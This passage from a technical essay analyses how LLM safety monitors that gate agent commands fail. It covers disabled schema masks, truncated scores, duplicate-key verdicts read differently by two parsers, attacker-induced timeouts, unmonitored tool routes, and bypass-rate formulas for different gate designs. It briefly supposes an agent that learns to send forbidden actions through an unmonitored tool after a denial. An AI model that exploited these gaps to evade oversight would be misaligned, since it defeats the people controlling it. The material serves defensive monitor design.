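| `responseJsonSchema` | 20 of 20 matched | 0 of 20 matched |
| `responseFormat` | 20 of 20 matched | 20 of 20 matched |

The same setting worked in one service and had no effect in the other. Han and Kim's simplest outputs, which contained only a score, passed their checks whether or not the setting worked, because the model followed the instructions in the prompt, so only longer, nested outputs exposed the fault. Once they switched settings, 27 of about 130,000 outputs across the five judges were still unreadable after one retry.

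A developer can check whether a monitor's schema constraint is active by prompting the model for the decision "banana" when the schema permits only its three usual decisions. If "banana" comes back, the constraint is off. An ordinary prompt can't show this, since a capable model will usually write "allow" or "deny" with or without the constraint. The test has to use the same service, model and settings as the real monitor.

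The same pattern occurs in other web services. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a people-search service that received a badly formatted range for company size. It discarded the filter, reported success and returned 160,884 records, most of them from companies outside the range. Another malformed range returned exactly the same number, which revealed the fault. In another call, the service did not recognise a reasonable name for a job title and returned no results and no error, as if no such people existed.

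Reasoning models can also produce unconstrained answers, because the server has to leave the mask off while the model thinks and switch it on for the answer. If the server fails to detect when the thinking ends, the mask stays off. vLLM's warning about Qwen3 Coder models, described earlier, concerns this kind of failure, where the server does not separate the reasoning from the answer.

In a proposed change to vLLM from May, *Fix reasoning end token missed by should_advance under async scheduling*, oneraghavan (2026) traced another such fault, which occurred when operators combined two features that speed up the server. Speculative decoding drafts several tokens quickly and has the main model check them together, while async scheduling prepares the next step before the current one has finished. vLLM looked for a marker in the most recent tokens to find the end of the thinking. With both features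 on, it could miscount those tokens and search an empty list. When that happened, it never found the marker and never applied the JSON grammar.

Another developer pointed out that the proposed fix was incomplete. The marker might appear in the middle of a batch of drafted tokens, and the mask would not have been applied to the tokens after it, so the model could, for example, have begun a Markdown code fence. oneraghavan withdrew the fix in favour of one that checks each batch before adding it to the output.

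In a related report, CatherineSue described vLLM ignoring another type of constraint on reasoning models such as gpt-oss. The server checked for the end of the reasoning only once, in the prompt, before the model had written anything. CatherineSue closed the report after finding a setting that solved the problem.

All of these faults leave the model's output unconstrained while the operator believes a token mask is being applied. If the monitor's code validates every reply, the result is more unusable verdicts. The faults are dangerous when developers have taken the provider's promise literally and removed the validator, or when a gate blocks only when the decision is "deny".

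### Cut-off replies and stalled servers

Hidden reasoning can also use up the tokens meant for the verdict. Han and Kim first gave Claude Opus 5.5 a limit of 64 tokens for a short score, and in a pilot the model's reasoning cut off 9 of 90 outputs. They raised the limit to 512. In *thinking_token_budget silently ignored*, a user on vLLM's forum reported that Qwen3.5-9B sometimes spent its whole token allowance reasoning about dense documents and never wrote any JSON. The user had tried to cap the reasoning, but the server ignored the setting without reporting an error.

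JSON offers some protection against truncation because a reply that stops early lacks its closing brace, but a bare number has no end marker. Suppose a monitor returns only a risk score from 0 to 100, and the gate approves any command that scores below 80. If the model is generating 95 and the reply ends after the first digit, the gate reads 9 and runs the command. A repair step that adds missing braces would create the same problem in JSON by turning `{"risk_score": 9` into a valid object. Checking the provider's stop reason prevents both mistakes.

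Constraint engines can also bring down the server. In each of the vLLM advisories below, someone who can send requests to the server can disrupt it for everyone else.

| Advisory | What a request can do |
|---|---|
| XGrammar's cache, April 2025 | Fill the server's memory with compiled grammars |
| Outlines' cache | Fill the disk with compiled grammars |
| XGrammar and Outlines text patterns, July 2026 | Hang the server with a pattern that takes extremely long to compile |

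OSV's *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9* (2025) covers the first, Corgea's *vLLM denial of service via outlines unbounded cache on disk* the second, and OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) the third. vLLM's developers fixed the third in version 0.24.0. In a Hugging Face report, *tool_choice*, a user of that version wrote that with the model GLM-5.2, XGrammar sometimes crashed, and sometimes found no acceptable next token and ran until the client ended the request. The user suspected that the grammar lacked, and so blocked, a special marker the model uses for its reasoning.

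These faults make the monitor unavailable rather than producing a false "allow", so the action runs only if the gate fails open. But an attacker can use them to choose when the monitor fails, so a monitor is safer on a server that does not accept schemas or patterns from outside users.

### When two parsers read different verdicts

A verdict can also change its meaning between two programs that both accept it. This reply contains the decision twice:

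```json
{"rationale": "The branches may be shared.", "risk": "high",
 "decision": "deny", "decision": "allow"}
```

RFC 8259, the internet standard for JSON, recommends unique names within an object but does not require them. It warns that software handles duplicates unpredictably: many parsers keep only the last value, some raise an error, and others return every pair. If a verdict has a `decision` field set to "deny" followed by another set to "allow", the standard parsers in Python and JavaScript keep the last value, "allow", while a program that searches for the first `decision` field gets "deny".

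If the gate uses one kind of parser and the logging software uses the other, the branch disappears while the log records a denial, so the monitor would appear to have worked to an engineer who later investigates.

Schema validation doesn't normally catch duplicate keys, because the parser discards one of the values before the validator receives the object. A constrained-decoding mask prevents duplicates if it is on and enforces the schema's full grammar, which allows each field only once. Without the mask, a model might revise its answer by adding a second decision field, or copy one from hostile text in the command.

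Attackers have exploited this kind of disagreement between parsers. In 2017, the developers of the CouchDB database fixed a fault in which one component checked a new user's permissions with a JavaScript parser and another read them with an Erlang parser. An ordinary user could become an administrator by listing the permissions twice.

Capital letters can cause a similar conflict. Go's original JSON package ignores capitalization when matching field names, so a later `"Decision": "allow"` can replace an earlier `"decision": "deny"`. A schema rejects that reply only if it forbids extra fields. To avoid both problems, a developer can parse the reply once, with the parser set to reject duplicate names, and pass the resulting object to the validator, the gate and the log.

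### From a correct verdict to the gate

The last part of the path involves no language model. In the NeMo Guardrails fault described earlier, for example, a detector's positive result never reached the decision to block. Liao sorted this and the other 17 confirmed failures into four families by the first link that broke.

| Family | Cases | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 5 | The evidence was in a part of the message that the check did not use | A forbidden tool call nested inside another message |
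| Adapter | 5 | A positive result did not lead to an action | The NeMo detector |
| Authority | 4 | Two fields described the same event, and the software trusted the wrong one | Harmless text alongside a tool call recorded elsewhere |
| Surface | 4 | A new kind of input reached the application without inspection | Images, or text that arrives in a live stream |

A small labeling fault caused the carrier failure in Invariant, a tool that checks agents' actions against a policy. Invariant correctly matched a forbidden tool call inside a message, but it had labeled only the outer message as pending, so it discarded the match as no longer pending.

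In an authority failure, the monitor may judge correctly what it checks but check the wrong thing. For example, an agent's message could say "I'll list the branches" while its structured tool call deletes them, and a monitor that reads only the text would have no reason to object. Liao also describes a case where the software replaced an agent's public identity with that of an internal copy, so rules tied to the public name no longer applied.

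LiteLLM, which connects applications to many model providers, had four of the 18 failures found across the 11 groups of projects. Promptfoo had three, and NeMo Guardrails and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel had two each. Six of the 18 were in code written in languages other than Python. Of the 14 that affected enforcement, five let through content the software should have blocked or rewritten, three let a tool run past a point where it should have stopped, and six involved a rule, limit or check that did not take effect. Liao observed the real action in seven of these 14 and a failure at a configured control in six others. The remaining one relied on a simulated program at the end of the chain.

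Nine of the 18 cases were faults in protection that was already supposed to work. Another eight arose because the software began supporting a new kind of input before anyone extended the policy to cover it, and one fitted neither description. Liao did not show that any of the 18 had worked properly before, so they do not prove that updates break monitors.

The sample does not show how common such faults are. Because Liao started from public repairs, the sample also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed. A random batch of 55 accepted code changes contained no confirmed cases. A later search through 300 recently closed proposals found one more confirmed case and three undecided ones. Because these figures count repairs, a project may have a high count simply because its developers look harder for faults.

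### Testing the path with a canary

Liao confirmed each failure with a test the paper calls a canary contract. A canary is a harmless marker that the policy should catch, such as a made-up password or the name of a forbidden tool. The test puts the canary only in the part of the path under examination and runs the same input through the faulty and repaired versions of the software. It then checks whether the canary reached the monitor and whether the software took the right action.

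Where a test places the marker matters more than which marker it uses. A typical attack prompt might repeat the forbidden text in several fields. If the monitor reads any one of them, the test passes, even if the monitor ignores the others.

For the branch example, a developer could replace the model with a fixed reply, so that a wrong judgement cannot affect the result:

```
monitor_reply = '{"rationale": "Test", "risk": "high", "decision": "deny"}'

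request("git push origin --delete canary-branch")

check: the monitor's prompt contained "canary-branch"
check: the gate reported a block
check: canary-branch still exists on the server
```

If the first check fails, the evidence did not reach the monitor. If the first passes but the second fails, the verdict did not reach the gate. The third check is needed because a gate can report a block after the command has already run. The test needs a scratch project because a fault will delete the branch.

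In a comparison on five of the cases, Liao found that ordinary software tests passed despite the faults because the application itself worked normally. Checking only whether the monitor received the marker was not enough either, because in NeMo Guardrails and in Haystack, another toolkit, the evidence was visible but the action still went ahead.

A canary tests only one route, so developers need several. They could put one at the end of a very long command, where the early version of Codex's reviewer might have cut it out of the prompt, and others in a nested tool call, an image or a live stream. When OpenAI extended that reviewer to subagents and connected tools, each new route would have needed its own canary.

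## Which design lets the fewest harmful actions through

A forbidden action runs if the monitor approves it, if the gate lets it through without a usable verdict, or if a correct verdict never reaches the gate. Leaving that last case aside for now, three numbers set the share of forbidden actions that run:

- m is the chance that the monitor returns no usable verdict on a forbidden action.
- d is the share of those actions that the gate runs anyway. It is 0 if the gate always fails closed and 1 if it always fails open.
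- w is the chance that a usable verdict wrongly says "allow".

```
bypass = m × d + (1 − m) × w
```

In an invented example, a monitor with unconstrained output returns "deny" on 85% of forbidden actions, "allow" on 10%, and nothing usable on the other 5%. The unusable share, m, is therefore 5%, and the share of usable verdicts that are wrong, w, is 10/95, or about 10.5%. If a mask prevents every unusable verdict, m falls to zero.

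| Design | Calculation | Forbidden actions that run |
|---|---|---|
| Free writing, fail open | 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.105 | 15.0% |
| Free writing, fail closed | 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 0.105 | 10.0% |
| Mask, same judgement | 0 + 1 × 0.105 | 10.5% |
| Mask, judgement five points worse | 0 + 1 × 0.155 | 15.5% |

Changing the default from open to closed lowers the share of harmful actions let through by five percentage points. Adding a constrained-decoding mask to the fail-closed design raises that share by half a point, even if the monitor judges as well as before.

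### Why accuracy and bypass can rise together

The formula that Nguyen and colleagues apply to the correct answer applies to every valid answer, including wrong ones. Here the permitted verdicts have a combined probability, Z, of 0.95, and dividing by Z raises "deny" from 85% to 89.5% and "allow" from 10% to 10.5%.

The fail-closed gate now stops 89.5% of forbidden actions, down from 90%. It was already blocking the 5% for which the monitor's answer was unreadable, and a few of those actions are now approved. An ordinary accuracy test would still show a 4.5-point improvement, because it counts unreadable answers as wrong and most of those answers are now correct denials.

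If the constraint also costs L points of judgement, the masked bypass is w + L. Setting that equal to the bypass of each free-writing design gives the break-even points:

```
against failing open:    L = m × (1 − w) =  4.5 points
against failing closed:  L = −m × w      = −0.5 points
```

Constrained decoding can make the monitor's judgement up to 4.5 points worse and still let fewer harmful actions through than a gate that fails open. It has to improve the monitor's judgement by half a point to let fewer through than free writing with a fail-closed gate.

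When its conditions hold, the theorem also implies that masking cannot push "deny" below 85%, so bypass cannot exceed 15%, the same rate as failing open. The 15.5% in the table could arise only if the constraint also changed something else, such as how the monitor reasons before it decides.

### What a forced verdict says

The figure of 10.5% assumes that the verdicts the mask creates are as reliable as the rest. They may not be, because a monitor that fails to answer properly may be confused about the case. Let u be the chance that a verdict says "allow" when the monitor would otherwise have returned nothing usable:

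```
masked bypass = m × u + (1 − m) × w
```

This is the original formula with u in place of d. The mask moves the decision about an action that would otherwise have no readable verdict from the gate's code to the model. Bypass is 12.5% if half of the forced verdicts are "allow" and 15% if all of them are.

There is no direct measurement of u for a safety monitor, but other tasks give some idea. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) had three open models read other models' analyses of code and report whether each analysis found a vulnerability. About 5,200 of the analyses contained no verdict line, yet the three readers declined to give an answer for only 0.2% to 0.3% of these. Their answers split roughly evenly between "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable", and the resulting scores depended on which reader was used. The benchmark pairs vulnerable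 functions with safe ones, so an even split does not prove that the readers were guessing.

Recovering rejected verdicts can also raise accuracy on one kind of case and lower it on another. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a strict parser rejected 58.3% of a model's true-or-false labels, mostly because the model had added an explanation after the JSON. A more tolerant parser cut the failures to 1.9% and raised overall accuracy from 85.7% to 90.2%. On true claims that had been negated to make them false, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 72.6%, so the strict parser had been discarding correct answers. On true claims that stayed true, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.5% because the strict parser had been discarding wrong answers. A monitor's developer who saw only the overall gain would not know whether accuracy on forbidden actions had risen or fallen.

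The mask turned almost all of the invalid outputs from Ray's small models into valid wrong answers, which is close to the worst case. These models were failing most of the problems anyway, so a competent monitor should do much better.

Logging Z, the total probability the model puts on the permitted words, can sometimes let the gate block actions that would have drawn unreadable answers without the constraint. If those answers come from a few actions with very low Z, the gate can block those actions, as Zhang and colleagues' check would suggest. If every action has the same 5% chance of an unreadable answer, Z is 0.95 for all of them and can't be used to decide which to block.

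### Where the mask earns its place

Masking is useful mainly because it keeps harmless actions from being blocked. If 2% of harmless actions get no usable verdict, a fail-closed gate blocks 200 in every 10,000, and masking prevents nearly all of those blocks. Anthropic's two-stage monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in testing, or 40 in 10,000, so adding formatting faults at a 2% rate would multiply the interruptions several times over.

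Suppose one reviewed action in 200 is forbidden, so that about 50 forbidden actions accompany 10,000 harmless ones. The exchange then looks like this:

| Effect of the mask on judgement | Extra forbidden actions that run | Needless blocks avoided for each one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | About 760 |
| Forced verdicts say "allow" half the time | 1.25 | 160 |
| Five points worse | 2.8 | About 72 |

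If a needless block wastes a minute, the mask is the better choice in the first row unless a forbidden action does more than about 12.5 hours of damage. In the last row, the threshold is 1 hour 12 minutes.

How much work a block wastes depends on the agent. Anthropic says that after a mistaken block, Claude Code usually retries once and finds another path. Blocks are more disruptive if they accumulate, because Claude Code ends the process when it reaches its block limit in a run with no user present. At a 2% failure rate, a gate that counted unreadable verdicts towards a limit of 20 blocks would reach it after about 1,000 harmless actions.

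Users who switch off the monitor because of needless blocks can also cancel the benefit of free writing. In the running example, its half-point advantage disappears once about 0.6% of forbidden actions occur in sessions without a monitor:

```
0.006 × 100% + 0.994 × 10.0% = 10.5%
```

That is very few annoyed users, so the mask could be the safer choice for a monitor that often breaks its format, even though it approves slightly more forbidden actions.

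Monitors vary widely in how often they break their output format. Broadwater found no unusable judgements among 72,620 from a judge without an enforced schema, using a simple parser that removed code fences and took the first JSON object. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, about 24% of one judge's free-text calls did not parse, but with an enforced schema at least 99.8% of every judge's verdicts were valid. Constrained decoding would barely help the first monitor, but the second could hardly work behind a fail-closed gate without it.

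### If the failures cluster on harmful inputs

Suppose the monitor fails to return a usable verdict on 30% of forbidden actions instead of 5%, perhaps because their contents make it refuse, while the usable verdicts it does return stay as reliable as before.

| Design | 5% unusable | 30% unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Free writing, fail open | 15.0% | 37.4% |
| Free writing, fail closed | 10.0% | 7.4% |
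| Mask, forced verdicts as reliable as the rest | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Mask, forced verdicts say "allow" half the time | 12.5% | 22.4% |
| Mask, judgement five points worse | 15.5% | 15.5% |

Failing open was slightly better than the mask with poor judgement but is now more than twice as bad. The fail-closed design improves because the gate blocks every action on which the monitor breaks down. Its advantage over the mask grows from half a point to at least three points. Hosted models whose refusals override the schema are an exception, because a fail-closed gate blocks the refused actions under either design.

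Evidence on whether failures cluster this way is mixed. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked a chatbot behind various defences and used a grader to decide whether each attack had worked. On one set of attacks, the grader gave no judgement in 490 cases, and a second grader classified 360 of them (73%) as successful attacks. Treating a missing judgement as "safe" would have hidden all 360. But about 62% of attacks in the whole set succeeded, so the ungraded cases were only somewhat worse than average. The set also contained no harmless requests for comparison.

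*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that failures were spread more evenly when Anthropic's Sonnet judged other models' replies. Sonnet's parsing failure rate stayed between 3.6% and 5.4% across versions of the judging prompt, which shows little clustering by prompt, but failures did vary with the model being judged. When failures were counted as harmful instead of excluded, the measured effect of changing the prompt rose from 4.2 points to 8.8 for MiniMax M2, but only from 25.0 to 25.2 for DeepSeek V3. *Pinned and Still Unstable* found no group of prompts that accounted for its judge's failures. These results don't establish how often a monitor that reads shell commands would fail on forbidden actions, so its developer has to measure that directly.

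If an attacker makes the monitor time out on a chosen action, m is 1 for that action and bypass equals d, whatever the format of the verdict.

### Asking again, or asking a person

Re-asking has nearly the same effect as masking. If each attempt at a forbidden action independently returns "allow" 10% of the time and nothing usable 5% of the time, the chance of an approval within three attempts is:

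```
0.10 + 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.05² × 0.10 = 10.5%
```

With unlimited attempts this converges to w, because repeating a request until the answer is valid discards the invalid answers. On harmless actions, three independent attempts would reduce the 200 needless blocks to less than one. If half of the 200 came from inputs that fail every time, about 100 would remain. Persistent failures on forbidden actions matter less, since the gate keeps blocking those actions.

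If unusable verdicts go to a person instead of being re-asked, d becomes the chance that the person approves the action. The testers in Anthropic's study approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With d at 0.864, bypass in the running example is 14.3%, close to the 15% for failing open.

That is probably too pessimistic for a well-designed fallback. The testers were not working on their own code, and they saw a stream of routine prompts in which nothing marked the dangerous one. A user who gets one clearly labelled question a day might do far better. The user would have to reject about 89% of the forbidden actions to match the masked design's 10.5%.

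### Verdicts that never reach the gate

The formula so far assumes that the monitor sees the action and that the gate obeys the verdict. Let r be the share of forbidden actions that run because one of these connections is broken:

```
bypass = r + (1 − r) × (m × d + (1 − m) × w)
```

If r is 1%, the bypass rate in the fail-closed design rises from 10.0% to 10.9%. That is a larger increase than the mask caused, and neither a better schema nor a stricter default would reduce it.

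An average of 1% can also be misleading, because these faults tend to affect one route completely. If the monitor never inspects calls to one newly connected tool, r is 1 for that tool and 0 elsewhere. An agent that learns to use that tool after a denial can get every forbidden action through it.

### The designs side by side

This table uses the original figures for forbidden actions, a 2% failure rate on harmless ones and no broken connections. It assumes that all the failures are formatting faults and that the mask leaves judgement unchanged.

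| Design | Forbidden actions that run | Needless blocks per 10,000 harmless actions | Added delay | What stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing, fail open | 15.0% | 0 | None | Wrong approvals, and missing verdicts unless the code reports them |
| Free writing, fail closed | 10.0% | 200 | None | Wrong approvals |
| Free writing, two re-asks, fail closed | 10.5% | Under 1, or up to 200 if failures repeat | Another call after each failure | Wrong approvals |
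| Free writing, ask a person | 14.3% | 0, but 200 questions | Until the user answers | Wrong approvals by the monitor or the user |
| Mask on the whole reply, fail closed | 10.5% | About 0 | Slight, at each token | Wrong approvals, including forced ones |
| Free reasoning, masked JSON, validation, fail closed | 10.5%, or less if the reasoning helps | About 0, plus any that validation rejects | The reasoning tokens | Wrong approvals that pass every check |

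Failing closed still matters in the masked designs. If 1% of calls time out, a masked monitor lets through 11.4% of forbidden actions when its gate fails open and 10.4% when it fails closed.

The ranking changes slightly if only silent bypasses count. A gate that fails open but alerts an engineer whenever it does so lets 15% of forbidden actions run, 10% silently and 5% with an alert. Its silent rate equals that of the fail-closed design and is slightly lower than the mask's. But this comparison makes failing open look safer than it is, because an alert after a shared branch has been deleted helps only if somebody can restore it.

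For most monitors, the last design in the table is the sensible starting point. Its bypass rate on these figures is half a percentage point higher than that of free writing with a fail-closed gate, but better reasoning could easily make up the difference. Plain free writing is preferable when the monitor almost never breaks its format, or when a forbidden action would be so damaging that preventing one justifies 760 needless blocks.

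### What an operator has to measure

The calculation needs separate figures for forbidden and harmless actions:

- **Unusable verdicts (m):** how often they occur, and how many are malformed, cut off, refused or late. A mask helps only with malformed ones.
- **Wrong but valid verdicts (w):** how often a readable verdict approves a forbidden action, and how often one denies a harmless action.
- **The gate's actual default (d):** whether a harmless test action runs when the operator disconnects the monitor or feeds the gate a broken reply.
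- **Forced verdicts (u):** what the masked monitor says about actions that got no usable verdict without the mask.
- **Broken connections (r):** the canary results for each route, not an average over all of them.

No published study or deployment appears to report all of these for one monitor. Ray comes closest for the model's outputs, recommending that developers track schema validity, answer accuracy, usable accuracy and the rate of valid but wrong outputs. Ray's tests had no gate and did not distinguish forbidden actions from harmless ones. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that records a safety judge's parsing failures, model version, output format and retry rule. The card covers how stable the verdicts are, but not what a gate does with them.

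OpenAI and Anthropic report less about failures in their large deployments, and neither gives a rate of unusable verdicts. For Auto-review, OpenAI tracks how often the agent requests a review, approval and rejection rates, delay, user overrides and frequently flagged commands, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Anthropic reports needless blocks and missed dangerous actions.

Without that rate, outsiders cannot tell how good a fail-closed monitor's judgement is. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. The monitor may have always given a readable answer and been wrong 11% of the time, or 5% of its answers may have been unreadable, and therefore blocked, and 11.6% of the rest wrong. In the second case, fixing the formatting would let more dangerous commands through.

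Estimating w requires counting individual actions, but the Codex reviewer's score of 96.1% on the hard version of the MonitoringBench test is based on whole sessions. The reviewer passes a session if it would reject any action in it, so it could pass by blocking the fifth action after approving a harmful second one.

Attack tests on the complete product measure the sandbox and the reviewer together, against deliberate attacks. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents through hidden instructions. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time in Codex's Full Access mode and 5.8% with Auto-review, so about three in ten of the attacks that could have worked still did. Codex competes with Anthropic's own products, and the test used a browser connection that OpenAI did not build. The result cannot be used as a value for w, but it gives reason not to predict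 performance under attack from a figure based on mild test cases.

Small samples can hide the differences between the designs. Anthropic's 17% miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Verdicts also vary between runs. Weng and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol disagreed with itself in 6.3% of pairs of identical runs at temperature zero, many times the half-point effect of a mask in the example. Unusable verdicts are much easier to track, because software can count them without labelled answers. *Pinned and Still Unstable* abandoned any repeat run in which parsing errors exceeded 1%, and an operator could set a similar alarm on live traffic. The operator would have to track unusable verdicts on labelled forbidden test actions separately, because forbidden actions are too rare in ordinary use to affect the overall rate much.
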